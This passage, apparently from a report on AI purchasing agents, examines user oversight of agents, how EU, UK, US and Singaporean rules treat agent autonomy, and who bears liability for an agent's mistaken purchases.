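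In a survey of programmers for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of those who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so programmers may be less careful than these figures suggest.

### Understanding what the agent is doing

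Even attentive users can miss an agent's mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people supervised an agent that operated websites. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the first task, which was to put a pizza in a shopping basket, five of ten at the second and ten of twelve at the third. Participants missed small but important errors, and some checked much less than others.

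In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used an agent try OpenAI's Operator and a rival, Manus. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, one of which was to plan a three-day holiday with flights and accommodation. Fourteen people ran into a technical error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many of its users didn't realise anything had gone wrong.

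Participants also misunderstood their own role. When Operator asked one participant to "take over" to sign in to an account, the participant thought the agent was handing back the whole job. Others wanted to choose their own flights because they couldn't easily explain how they weighed stops, departure times and frequent-flyer miles. Several asked for a way to pause or stop the agent. Newer products such as Dots have one, but it only helps users who know that something is wrong.

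Despite all this, participants gave Operator an average usability score of 88.8 out of 100 on the holiday task and Manus 78.0. People can evidently rate an agent highly without knowing what it is doing. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain part of the enthusiasm.

### Approving each step or watching the whole

If people approve so many actions without checking them, watching the agent and interrupting it might work better than approving each action. Anthropic advises policymakers not to require approval for every action, but to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The rise in interruptions among experienced users somewhat supports this advice, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

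But Anthropic didn't measure whether those interruptions prevented any harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Both reasons concern getting the work done properly, so they show little about whether users would notice a dangerous action. A lack of interruptions doesn't prove that users are inattentive, either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with faults planted in code, warns that a user who does little may be thinking hard and that a busy one may be checking only superficially.

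Watching an agent also works only if the person has time to react. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a file and restore the old version, but a card payment takes a moment, and the buyer may be asleep. A veto period, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, allows more time but doesn't help a buyer who misses the message. For a non-refundable fare, approval in advance is still better, even if people do it badly.

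They might do it less badly if the agent asked earlier. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a 48-person study by Zhou and colleagues in which participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end. The Lisbon agent could show the user two or three flights with their refund terms before it looks for a hotel, while changing the plan still costs nothing. The user would then be choosing between trips, which is more like reviewing a plan than approving another payment.

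## How regulators distinguish degrees of autonomy

If the user of the Lisbon agent signs a €600 mandate instead of approving each payment, the agent has more autonomy on most scales, but the change makes little difference under EU law. The AI Act mentions autonomy several times but does not rank it. The duties it imposes depend mostly on what a system is for. Under data protection law, it matters whether a person took part in a decision. Guidance elsewhere treats autonomy as a matter of degree but does not assign numbers to it.

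### Autonomy as an entry condition

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The Act doesn't provide a scale for these levels of autonomy. According to Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the phrase means that a system has "some degree of independence" from human involvement, and any reasonable degree is enough.

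Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system fails the autonomy condition only if people operate it entirely by hand. A system that needs a person to type in every input still meets the condition if it produces an output that nobody has specified exactly. The chatbot, the fare-finder and the Lisbon agent all qualify, however many approval steps they have. The scripted booker probably qualifies too, because its language model picks the hotel.

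The EU AI Act distinguishes AI systems from other software by their ability to infer, and excludes software that only follows rules people have written. It therefore covers a chatbot that answers one question at a time but not a bank's standing order, even though the order can pay the rent for years without anyone's involvement. The European Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand".

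The fare-watcher, which predicts low prices without a language model, is harder to classify. Learning from past prices normally counts as inference, but the Commission excludes some uses of long-established methods such as linear regression. The Act might therefore not cover a fare-watcher that fits a straight line to last year's fares, but it would cover one that uses a neural network, even if both bought the same tickets.

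### A stricter meaning of "autonomous"

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, reserves the word "autonomy" for something much rarer. It ranks systems by their *automation*, and a system can reach the top of that ranking without being autonomous:

| Stage | What the standard describes | The Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The operator controls everything | The user books alone |
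| 1, assistance | The system assists the operator | It suggests dates |
| 2, partial automation | Some functions run automatically under outside control | It fills in forms while the user directs it |
| 3, conditional automation | The system does a specific job while someone stands ready to take over | It shops while the user stays available |
| 4, high automation | The system does parts of its mission without outside intervention | It fills the basket alone, and the user approves the payment |
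| 5, full automation | The system does its whole mission without outside intervention | It buys the trip under a mandate |
| Autonomy | The system can change its own goals or intended domain without outside control or oversight | Sent to book a weekend, it goes into property instead |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses "full autonomy" to mean stage 5 and assigns the last row to "the domain of science fiction". A dot that notices a cheaper television and proposes a refund has found its own task, which is a small step towards the last row. But it stays within a domain that OpenAI chose, and its user can pause it.

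The difference in vocabulary could mislead buyers. A supplier could truthfully call its shopping agent "not autonomous" under ISO/IEC 22989, even though the agent meets the AI Act's autonomy condition and is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

### What the agent is for

Among the AI systems that the AI Act permits, "high-risk" ones face the most demanding rules. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that needs outside safety checks, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit, education and border control. Booking holidays isn't on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, so the Commission can't treat an AI travel agent as high-risk merely because it acts alone.

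The Commission reasons that a person's involvement has "no effect on the classification" of a system because it doesn't change what the system is for. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore normally covered by the high-risk rules even if a recruiter reads every application, while an AI travel agent that can spend €50,000 on a card without approval normally isn't.

| Job | High-risk under the draft? | Would adding an approval step change the answer? |
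|---|---|---|
| Book a weekend in Lisbon | No | No |
| Refund a customer's order | Normally not | No |
| Assess a company's credit from its accounts | No, unless it also evaluates someone's personal finances | No |
| Assess a person's credit | Normally yes | Not by itself |
| Rank job applicants | Normally yes | Not by itself |

The same model in the same loop could do all five jobs.

A provider can exempt a system on the list if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished, but not if it profiles people. Human involvement can help show that the system's task is minor, but requiring human approval isn't enough on its own to qualify. This seems wise because, if the rules depended on a level of autonomy, a developer could lower an agent's level by adding an approval button, and the evidence on approval prompts suggests that many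 people would press it without looking.

The European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a company could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a hiring decision among several agents.

General assistants are harder to classify than travel agents because their purpose is whatever the user asks. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising still promoted them. OpenAI's slogan that Dots can "handle everything" could therefore be a problem, since it covers high-risk uses such as sorting job applications.

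Hogan Lovells, a law firm, calls this "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules and warns that it could cover both providers and deployers of general-purpose agents. Two agents could then book the same Lisbon trip in the same way, and only one would count as high-risk, because of what its maker offered in other marketing. But the draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

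The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was a shortage of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

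Some duties already apply to the Lisbon agent, regardless of its autonomy. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with AI. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) mentions agents alongside chatbots. The person who asked for the trip presumably knows they are using AI, so the rule matters more to someone like a hotel receptionist who negotiates a late check-in by email with what seems to be a guest.

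### Where the AI Act weighs autonomy

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the agents that developers build on them, with the strictest duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, unless its provider shows that it does not pose such a risk, or if the Commission designates it. One of the criteria for designation in Annex XIII covers the model's benchmark results, its "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can use. Recital 111 also mentions autonomy and tools, along with factors such as the number of users.

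According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, these factors can be decisive. They are most likely to be decisive for a model below the computing threshold, because a larger one normally qualifies without them. A small model that is unusually good at working alone might be designated for that reason.

It isn't obvious how to measure the autonomy of a model by itself, because the same model may run in a fare-finder that can't pay and in an agent that buys flights overnight. The model has no approval steps of its own, and developers decide which tools to connect. The Commission would probably have to consider what the model can do once somebody gives it tools and leaves it running. That is a question about capability, which may be why Annex XIII puts autonomy in the same item as benchmarks. Designation obliges the model's provider to manage risks across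 many uses, but it doesn't add an approval step to any individual use, such as the Lisbon purchase.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires human oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system.

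If these rules covered the Lisbon agent, effective oversight would have to come before the payment, because nobody can "reverse" the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. The stop button would also need some thought, because it has to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Stopping the agent during a search is harmless, but stopping it after it books the flight and before it books the hotel leaves the user with a flight but no hotel. The provider might have the agent reserve a refundable room before it buys the flight, so that the user can still cancel the room if the agent is stopped between the two bookings.

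Article 14 doesn't prescribe particular measures for each level of autonomy. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally verify a match before the deployer acts on it. For other systems, the provider has to judge which measures are proportionate.

The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, given how many dangerous commands the professional testers approved in Anthropic's experiment. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests drawing on data protection law, which already requires human involvement to be "meaningful".

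### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. Organisations can make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

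Article 22 of the GDPR distinguishes only between decisions in which a person took a real part and those in which nobody did. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities excludes token reviews, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Having a bank employee at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22.

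The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, organisations must consider how far they relied on profiling. The UK permits more of these decisions than the EU does, provided that people receive an explanation and can challenge the result. It sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

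This test suits an arrangement like Allianz's system for spoiled food, where agents assess a claim and an employee decides whether to pay. If a European insurer copied it, the employee would need to have a real influence on the decision. If the employee always followed the agents' summary, that would be weak evidence of such influence, although it might be right to follow a good summary nearly every time.

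Article 22 fits the Lisbon purchase less well. A booking creates a contract, so it arguably has a legal effect on the user. But the user asked for it, and the person who approves the basket is the person the rule is supposed to protect. When lawmakers wrote Article 22, they had in mind organisations that make decisions about other people. A customer's tap on "yes" is hardly a review by the company that runs the agent. If the agent buys on its own under a signed mandate, the company could probably rely on explicit consent, though it would have to offer human intervention afterwards.

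Article 22 is more likely to matter on the seller's side. If the agent tries to pay for the trip in instalments and the lender's software refuses, that refusal is a decision about the user made with no human involved, regardless of how many questions the user's own agent asked along the way.

Agents also make it harder to tell which step counts as the decision. If a letting agency's software sifts 50 applications for a flat and shows the owner three, the owner chooses the tenant, but nobody has looked at the other 47 applications. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the sifting could itself count as a decision. Osmond and Jego quote a warning from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that agents could increase automated decision-making by automating many tasks quickly.

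The EU's rules may still change. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation after lawmakers had finished amending the AI Act.

### Checkpoints and spectrums

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly.

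The framework treats an agent's level of autonomy as one factor in how likely the agent is to cause harm. How severe the harm could be depends on other factors, including the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Under this approach, an agent that buys flights unsupervised needs tighter limits than one that sets reminders unsupervised.

Under the framework, people should approve an agent's work at "checkpoints", which include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour. Users can also set their own checkpoints, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. The Lisbon agent could search without approval but would stop for it before buying the flight. Organisations still have to decide which actions are serious enough to need a checkpoint, and because the framework is voluntary, they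 can be lenient.

The main US reference, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary but looser. It describes arrangements from fully autonomous to fully manual without dividing that range into levels, and it relies heavily on testing and evaluation. Osmond and Jego object that such tests compare a fixed output with a known answer, whereas an agent may take a different route each time. Their objection applies to some tests, but not to *τ-bench*, which checks the final state of the database, whatever route the agent took.

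Some British firms want regulators to use degrees of autonomy more directly. The DRCF (2026) summarised its discussions with them in April, a month after publishing its own five-level scale. The firms asked for duties that reflect a system's actual behaviour, its degree of autonomy and the risks in the setting where people use it, rather than a simple division between agentic and non-agentic products. Duties might differ between tools for businesses and tools for consumers, and between financial agents and agents that organise calendars.

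Skyscanner, the flight comparison company, took part in one of the discussions and is exploring agents for travel search and booking. Under a graduated scheme, an agent that only compared fares would presumably have lighter duties than one that paid for them. The duties would also depend on the sector and the type of customer, not just on autonomy. The summary leaves open who would measure autonomy and at what point the duties would increase.

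The firms also suggested that an agent's authority should expire once its task is done, so an agent looking for a mortgage would stop when the customer had one. This idea is easier to put into practice. The Lisbon agent would lose its permission to spend once it had booked the trip. If the hotel cancelled a week later, the agent would have to ask before booking another.

### Should agents have their own legal category?

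The Commission considers a separate legal category for AI agents unnecessary. It notes that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently, and that the boundary with other kinds of AI is blurry and still moving. An agent normally contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both already apply. The Commission describes its thinking as "only preliminary".

Nannini and colleagues largely accept this approach. They regard the lack of a definition as deliberate, because it lets the law regulate systems without being tied to one type of software. They argue that an agent's duties depend on where it operates, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. They advise providers to start by listing all the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the Lisbon agent, that list would include the airline that receives a passport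 number and the friend named on the second ticket, who may not have agreed to any of this.

But Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply with the Act if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted. An agent's behaviour can change after release as it accumulates memories or gains access to new tools. The Act distinguishes changes that the provider planned for from a "substantial modification", which can require a fresh assessment. Learning that the user dislikes early flights is clearly a planned change, but it is much less clear how to classify a hundred small changes that together produce an agent its developer wouldn't recognise.

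Osmond and Jego want a more fundamental change, with regulators focusing on the parts that determine what an agent can do, such as its instructions, its permissions, its sandbox and the code that runs its loop. They examined eleven official and academic frameworks and found technical mistakes throughout. They think the AI Act relies too much on a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, because developers can't foresee the steps an agent will choose as it works.

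The argument about foreseeability goes too far. A developer can't predict which hotel an agent will choose, but can easily predict that an agent with a stored card will sometimes buy the wrong thing. Osmond and Jego nearly concede this when they criticise the ICO, arguing that an agent's purpose can't become too wide by itself because its instructions and tools strictly limit it. If the limits are that strict, the range of possible harm is foreseeable even when the agent's exact actions aren't. And if the instructions can fail, as they do in a prompt injection attack, the ICO has reason to worry.

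Osmond and Jego make a stronger point about responsibility. The Act gives different duties to the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it. A travel company might put a freely available model in a loop and connect it to a live booking database, and most of the agent's power would then come from what the company added. They find no clear framework for this case. The draft guidelines partly address it, because a company takes on a provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. That doesn't help with a booking agent that never becomes high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidance on how responsibilities pass along the supply chain.

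Osmond and Jego also warn that defining agentic AI by a high level of autonomy creates a safe harbour just below that level. A single agent that plans, acts and uses tools could fall outside the definition, although it already poses the risks that concern regulators. This is a good argument against legal thresholds based on levels of autonomy and for the Commission's decision to ignore human involvement when it classifies a system, even though Osmond and Jego criticise the Act.

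A separate legal category for agents would need a definition, and existing definitions disagree about even simple programs. Most exclude or barely include the fare-watcher, which can spend its user's money as quickly as the Lisbon agent can. A rule for any software that makes purchases would cover both. Separate rules for agents are easier to justify where the loop itself causes the difficulty, for instance in recording tool calls or enforcing permissions outside the model. But lawmakers could require those things of any AI system that can pay, delete or publish, without defining an agent in law.

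*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for its future work in November 2026.

### Why levels worked for cars

Driving law has made more use of levels. California's rules for autonomous vehicles refer to SAE levels 3 to 5, and China has a national standard with six levels. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use numbered levels, but it similarly distinguishes features that need a "user-in-charge" ready to take over from features that don't. The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the feature is in control.

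The law already gave drivers a duty to control the car, so a level of driving automation can show when that duty passes to somebody else. Shoppers have no comparable duty to watch the software that buys their flights, so putting an agent at level 4 doesn't transfer any duty. Lawmakers would first have to decide what the user of an agent owes to other people, which may be very little when the agent is booking an ordinary weekend away.

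Cars also do one job, so regulators can examine a motorway feature on a motorway, and the main danger is a crash whatever the feature's level. An agent may book a hotel in the morning and answer a letter from the tax office in the afternoon, and each task puts different people at risk. Its user can also change its permissions between the two. Connecting a new account can raise an agent's budget from €20 to €1,000, whereas a car's owner can't so easily multiply the damage it could do in a crash.

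Legal levels of autonomy might still work for a single action such as payment, because banks already have duties to check whether the payer agreed. A rule could distinguish purchases the user approved individually from those covered by a signed mandate, and treat all others as unapproved. Signed records would let a bank tell them apart without knowing anything about the model. The records wouldn't help with errors outside payment, such as an agent sending a traveller's passport number to the wrong hotel.

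## Who answers for what the agent buys

Suppose the Lisbon agent works overnight under a signed €600 mandate. It buys flights for €410 and a non-refundable room for €170, but the room is in a town an hour from Lisbon. In the morning the user wants the €170 back. The hotel says it sold the room as advertised, the agent's supplier says it never promised a particular hotel, and the bank says the payment was within the limit. They may all be right, in which case the user loses €170 on a room that no person chose.

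### Whose contract it is

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, has rules for "electronic agents". These are programs that people use to start or answer transactions without reviewing each one, so the term covers both the Lisbon agent and the hotel's booking system. Under section 14, the two programs can form a contract between the user and the hotel even if no individual knew what the programs did or read the terms.

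Under the official commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The commentary also notes that AI might one day let programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves it to the courts to adapt if that happens.

A customer would be slightly better off with a human travel agent. If the agent booked something without authority, the customer could get out of the contract unless the customer's own conduct had given the hotel good reason to believe the agent was authorised. The hotel could then claim its loss from the agent. Software can't pay damages, and if it is only a tool, there is no second person whose authority a court could question. The practical difference is small, though, because a hotel that receives a valid card and the customer's name will usually have good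 reason to believe that the customer agreed.

Section 10 of UETA also covers errors. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the mistake promptly, return whatever they received and not have benefited from it. The rule suits someone who types the wrong date on a hotel site with no review page, but it fits the Lisbon booking poorly because the user's own software made the mistake. The user could argue that if the agent's booking counts as their act, its error should count as theirs too. But most checkouts do have a review page, and the hotel would reply that the agent had its chance to correct the booking there.

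Without that rule, the user must rely on the general law of mistake, which usually requires the other side to have known about the mistake or had reason to. Singapore's Court of Appeal applied this test to software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs exchanged ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the traders on the losing side had made an obvious mistake. The court asked what the programmer on the winning side had known when writing the program, since it always did the same thing with the same input. The court held that the exchange had broken its contract by reversing the trades.

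That test gives little guidance about a language model, whose developers have no particular hotel in mind and can't predict which one it will choose. The UN Commission on International Trade Law's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting has a more useful test. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

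The Lisbon user would probably fail this test, because people book rooms outside Lisbon every day and nothing about the order would alert the hotel. If the agent had booked 40 rooms for one traveller, the user would have a much better case. The model law is binding only in countries that enact it, but it suggests one reasonable limit on what users must answer for, protecting them from bizarre purchases but not from mediocre ones.

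European consumer law may help shoppers less than they expect. Buyers in the EU and the UK can normally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but not a hotel booking for particular dates. Sellers must also label the final button to make clear that clicking it commits the buyer to pay, or the consumer isn't bound. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a hotel booking on Booking.com and held that only the words on the button count. A vague label should free the Lisbon user from the booking too. It is less clear whether an agent's click on a properly labelled button counts as the consumer's acknowledgement of the obligation to pay, since the consumer never saw the button.

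### When the seller's software makes the mistake

Sellers also use software, and they can be liable for its mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after the trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812.

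Under that reasoning, if the hotel's chatbot had told the Lisbon agent that the room was refundable, the hotel would have trouble denying responsibility for the answer. Moffatt read the chatbot's answer and relied on it, but the Lisbon user relied on an agent that had read it, so the user would have one more step to prove. A court would probably accept this indirect reliance if a log showed that the answer led to the booking, because the hotel offered the chatbot to anyone who wanted to book.

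The case is weaker support for a claim against the agent's own provider, because Air Canada's chatbot gave false information, while the Lisbon agent may have described the room accurately and just made a bad choice. A small-claims tribunal's decision also doesn't bind other courts, although few would want to adopt Air Canada's theory.

### Claims against the agent's provider

The user has a contract with the company that supplies the agent, and the contract probably includes a warning that the agent makes mistakes. In the UK, a company that contracts to provide a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and it can't remove this duty in its terms. But reasonable care doesn't guarantee a good hotel, and a human travel agent can recommend a disappointing one without being negligent.

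Responsibility therefore depends largely on what the user asked for. The user asked for two nights in Lisbon, so a room an hour away arguably ignores the most basic instruction, while a room in an unattractive part of the city does not. If the user had added "refundable rooms only", the provider would have little excuse for a non-refundable booking, particularly if ordinary code could have enforced that rule. If the user had never mentioned refunds, they would have to argue that a careful provider makes its agent ask before any non-refundable purchase.

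Advertising can strengthen the claim. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said in its March 2026 guidance on agents that they are subject to the same consumer law as any other product. In its November statement on Muse, it added that a supplier's terms should match its marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. A company that promises its agent will "handle everything" but disclaims responsibility for every purchase in its terms would be taking a risk.

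The CMA discussed Muse with Meta for several weeks before the UK launch, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA expects suppliers to explain what it means to give an agent more access or autonomy, and to give people an easy way to change both. If the Lisbon user had turned off approvals on a screen with no mention of non-refundable purchases, this would count against the provider. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, a far bigger threat to Meta than one claim for €170. But the CMA's statement doesn't determine whether this user gets the money back.

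On 30 October 2026, the CMA and its three partner regulators set out how existing law applies to personal agents in a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). They say an agent's autonomy doesn't diminish the responsibility of the company that deploys it. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter from the same regulators telling ministers what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

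This principle prevents a company from using Air Canada's argument about its own agent, but it doesn't make the company liable for every purchase a customer regrets. A company answers to a regulator mostly for how it designs, describes and supervises its product, and it could do all of that properly and still have an agent that occasionally books the wrong hotel.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also holds companies responsible under consumer protection law for what their agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Two years earlier Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, had objected when it penalised a company because customers could use its AI writing tool to write fake reviews. The two positions can be reconciled because a person who writes fake reviews has chosen to deceive, whereas only the company's product chose the room outside Lisbon.

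CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes a bill from US Senator Mark Warner that would go further by creating a federal registry of trusted agents and requiring agents to operate like fiduciaries. Fiduciaries, such as trustees, must put their clients' interests first. This duty would help the Lisbon user if the agent had picked the room because the hotel paid its provider a commission, but less so if the agent had misjudged the distance.

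The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a wasted hotel payment on its own doesn't qualify.

### Whether the user authorised the payment

A customer who wants their money back has reason to claim from the bank, because it may have to refund an unauthorised payment quickly, without anyone deciding who was at fault. UK and EU law treat a payment as authorised if the payer consented to it in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. If a customer denies consenting, the bank has to prove that they did, and a record that somebody used the card isn't always enough.

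There are three ways the Lisbon agent might have paid:

- *The user approved the basket with Face ID.* The user authorised the payment, even if they barely looked at the hotel's address.
- *The agent paid under a signed mandate that the bank accepts.* The user probably authorised it too, because they agreed to a procedure in which they would be absent, and €170 was within the limit.
- *The agent typed a stored card number into the hotel's website.* This is the hardest case. The user gave the agent the card in order to buy things, which looks like consent, but may never have agreed with the bank that software could give consent on their behalf.

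In the third case, the bank might also argue that the customer broke its security rules by sharing the card or login. UK law normally limits a customer's share of the loss to £35 after someone steals or misuses a card, but a customer who was grossly negligent can lose the whole amount. It seems harsh to call a customer grossly negligent for using a product that a major technology company advertises for shopping, though less so if the bank had explicitly warned the customer not to connect it.

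All these rules concern whether the customer consented to a payment, not whether they were satisfied with the purchase. The bank receives the amount (€170), the hotel's name, a date and perhaps a code for the type of business, but not details such as "two nights in Lisbon" or "refundable only". Even Google's payment protocol doesn't send the list of items to the bank's side. A bank could check everything it received and correctly conclude that the payment was in order, even if the agent had booked the wrong stay.

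Under one UK and EU rule, customers can claim a refund within eight weeks if a payment was more than they could reasonably have expected. The rule applies when the payment goes through the seller, as card payments do, and the customer didn't agree to an exact amount. A user who had set no limit could try to claim a refund after an agent booked a €1,400 suite. The rule wouldn't help with a €170 room booked under a €600 cap, because the user's objection there is to the hotel, not the price.

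Customers can also ask their bank for a chargeback under the card network's rules. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that differ from their description. The hotel outside Lisbon would probably win a dispute on these grounds, because it exists, has the room ready and gave its correct address.

### Strong authentication and an absent buyer

For most online payments, UK and EU banks must use strong customer authentication. The customer must supply at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the customer must also see the amount and the payee, and the resulting code works only for that amount and payee.

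A €600 mandate fits this system poorly. The user signs it before the agent has found the hotel, so the user can't authenticate the payee or the exact amount. If the bank asks for authentication again at checkout, the user has to be available to respond, which defeats the purpose of letting the agent pay.

The exemptions weren't designed with agents in mind, but some may apply. EU rules let a payment company skip strong authentication for low-risk payments if its fraud rate is low enough:

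| Maximum card payment | Highest fraud rate allowed | What the agent could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | Neither the flights nor the room |
| €250 | 0.06% | The €170 room |
| €500 | 0.01% | The room and the €410 flights, if it pays for them separately |

A single €580 payment for the trip would exceed all three limits. The company must also judge each payment to be low risk, and a payment from an unfamiliar program to an unfamiliar hotel at 3 a.m. might not qualify.

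Sellers can also take payments without the customer present if the customer authenticated an earlier agreement with them. This works well for subscriptions and for hotels that charge for the minibar after checkout, but badly for an agent whose job is to find a seller the user has never dealt with.

A user might give the agent access to their text messages so that it can read the bank's one-time codes. The bank would then record a payment as properly authenticated even though no person had checked it. If the user later called that payment unauthorised, they would have to explain why the agent had the codes.

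Banks have a reason to be strict about payments made by agents. If a UK or EU bank doesn't require strong authentication and a payment turns out to be unauthorised, the customer bears no loss unless they committed fraud. A bank that made it easier for agents to pay could therefore be paying for more of the agents' mistakes.

### The American rule on shared access

In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days loses at most $50.

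The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a card, password or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. According to the official commentary, this applies even if the person does more than the consumer allowed. If someone lends a debit card to a cousin for groceries and the cousin buys a television, the cardholder pays for the television.

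When an agent exceeds its instructions, the consumer bears the loss under either of two readings of Regulation E. The "person" the regulation refers to could be the company behind the agent, in which case the consumer gave that company access and is liable for what it did. If the agent is instead just the consumer's tool, then the consumer made the transfer. How independent the agent was therefore makes little difference to who bears the loss.

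Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, similarly argues that under Regulation E, sharing a password can transfer liability to the customer. This argument is weaker if an attacker hijacks the agent, because the customer never gave the attacker access. A user who stops trusting an agent has reason to tell the bank as well as disconnect the account, because the bank's responsibility for later payments may depend on that notice.

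### Which agents need a financial licence

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has to decide which agent companies it should supervise. It published its expectations in November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a page for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Here, "authorisation" means the FCA's permission for a company to carry out regulated activities, rather than a customer's approval of a payment.

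As Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports, a company's need for this permission depends on what its agent does, and calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt it. Regulated activities can include payment services, credit broking and financial advice. For a travel agent in software, the result might look like this:

| What the agent does | Likely position |
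|---|---|
| Compares fares and hotels | No financial permission needed for this alone |
| Fills in a basket that the user pays for with a card | Probably none, though the details matter |
| Starts payments from the user's bank account | Payment services, so probably needed |
| Finds a lender so that the user can pay in instalments | Credit broking, so probably needed |
| Advises the user to sell shares to pay for the trip | Financial advice, so probably needed |

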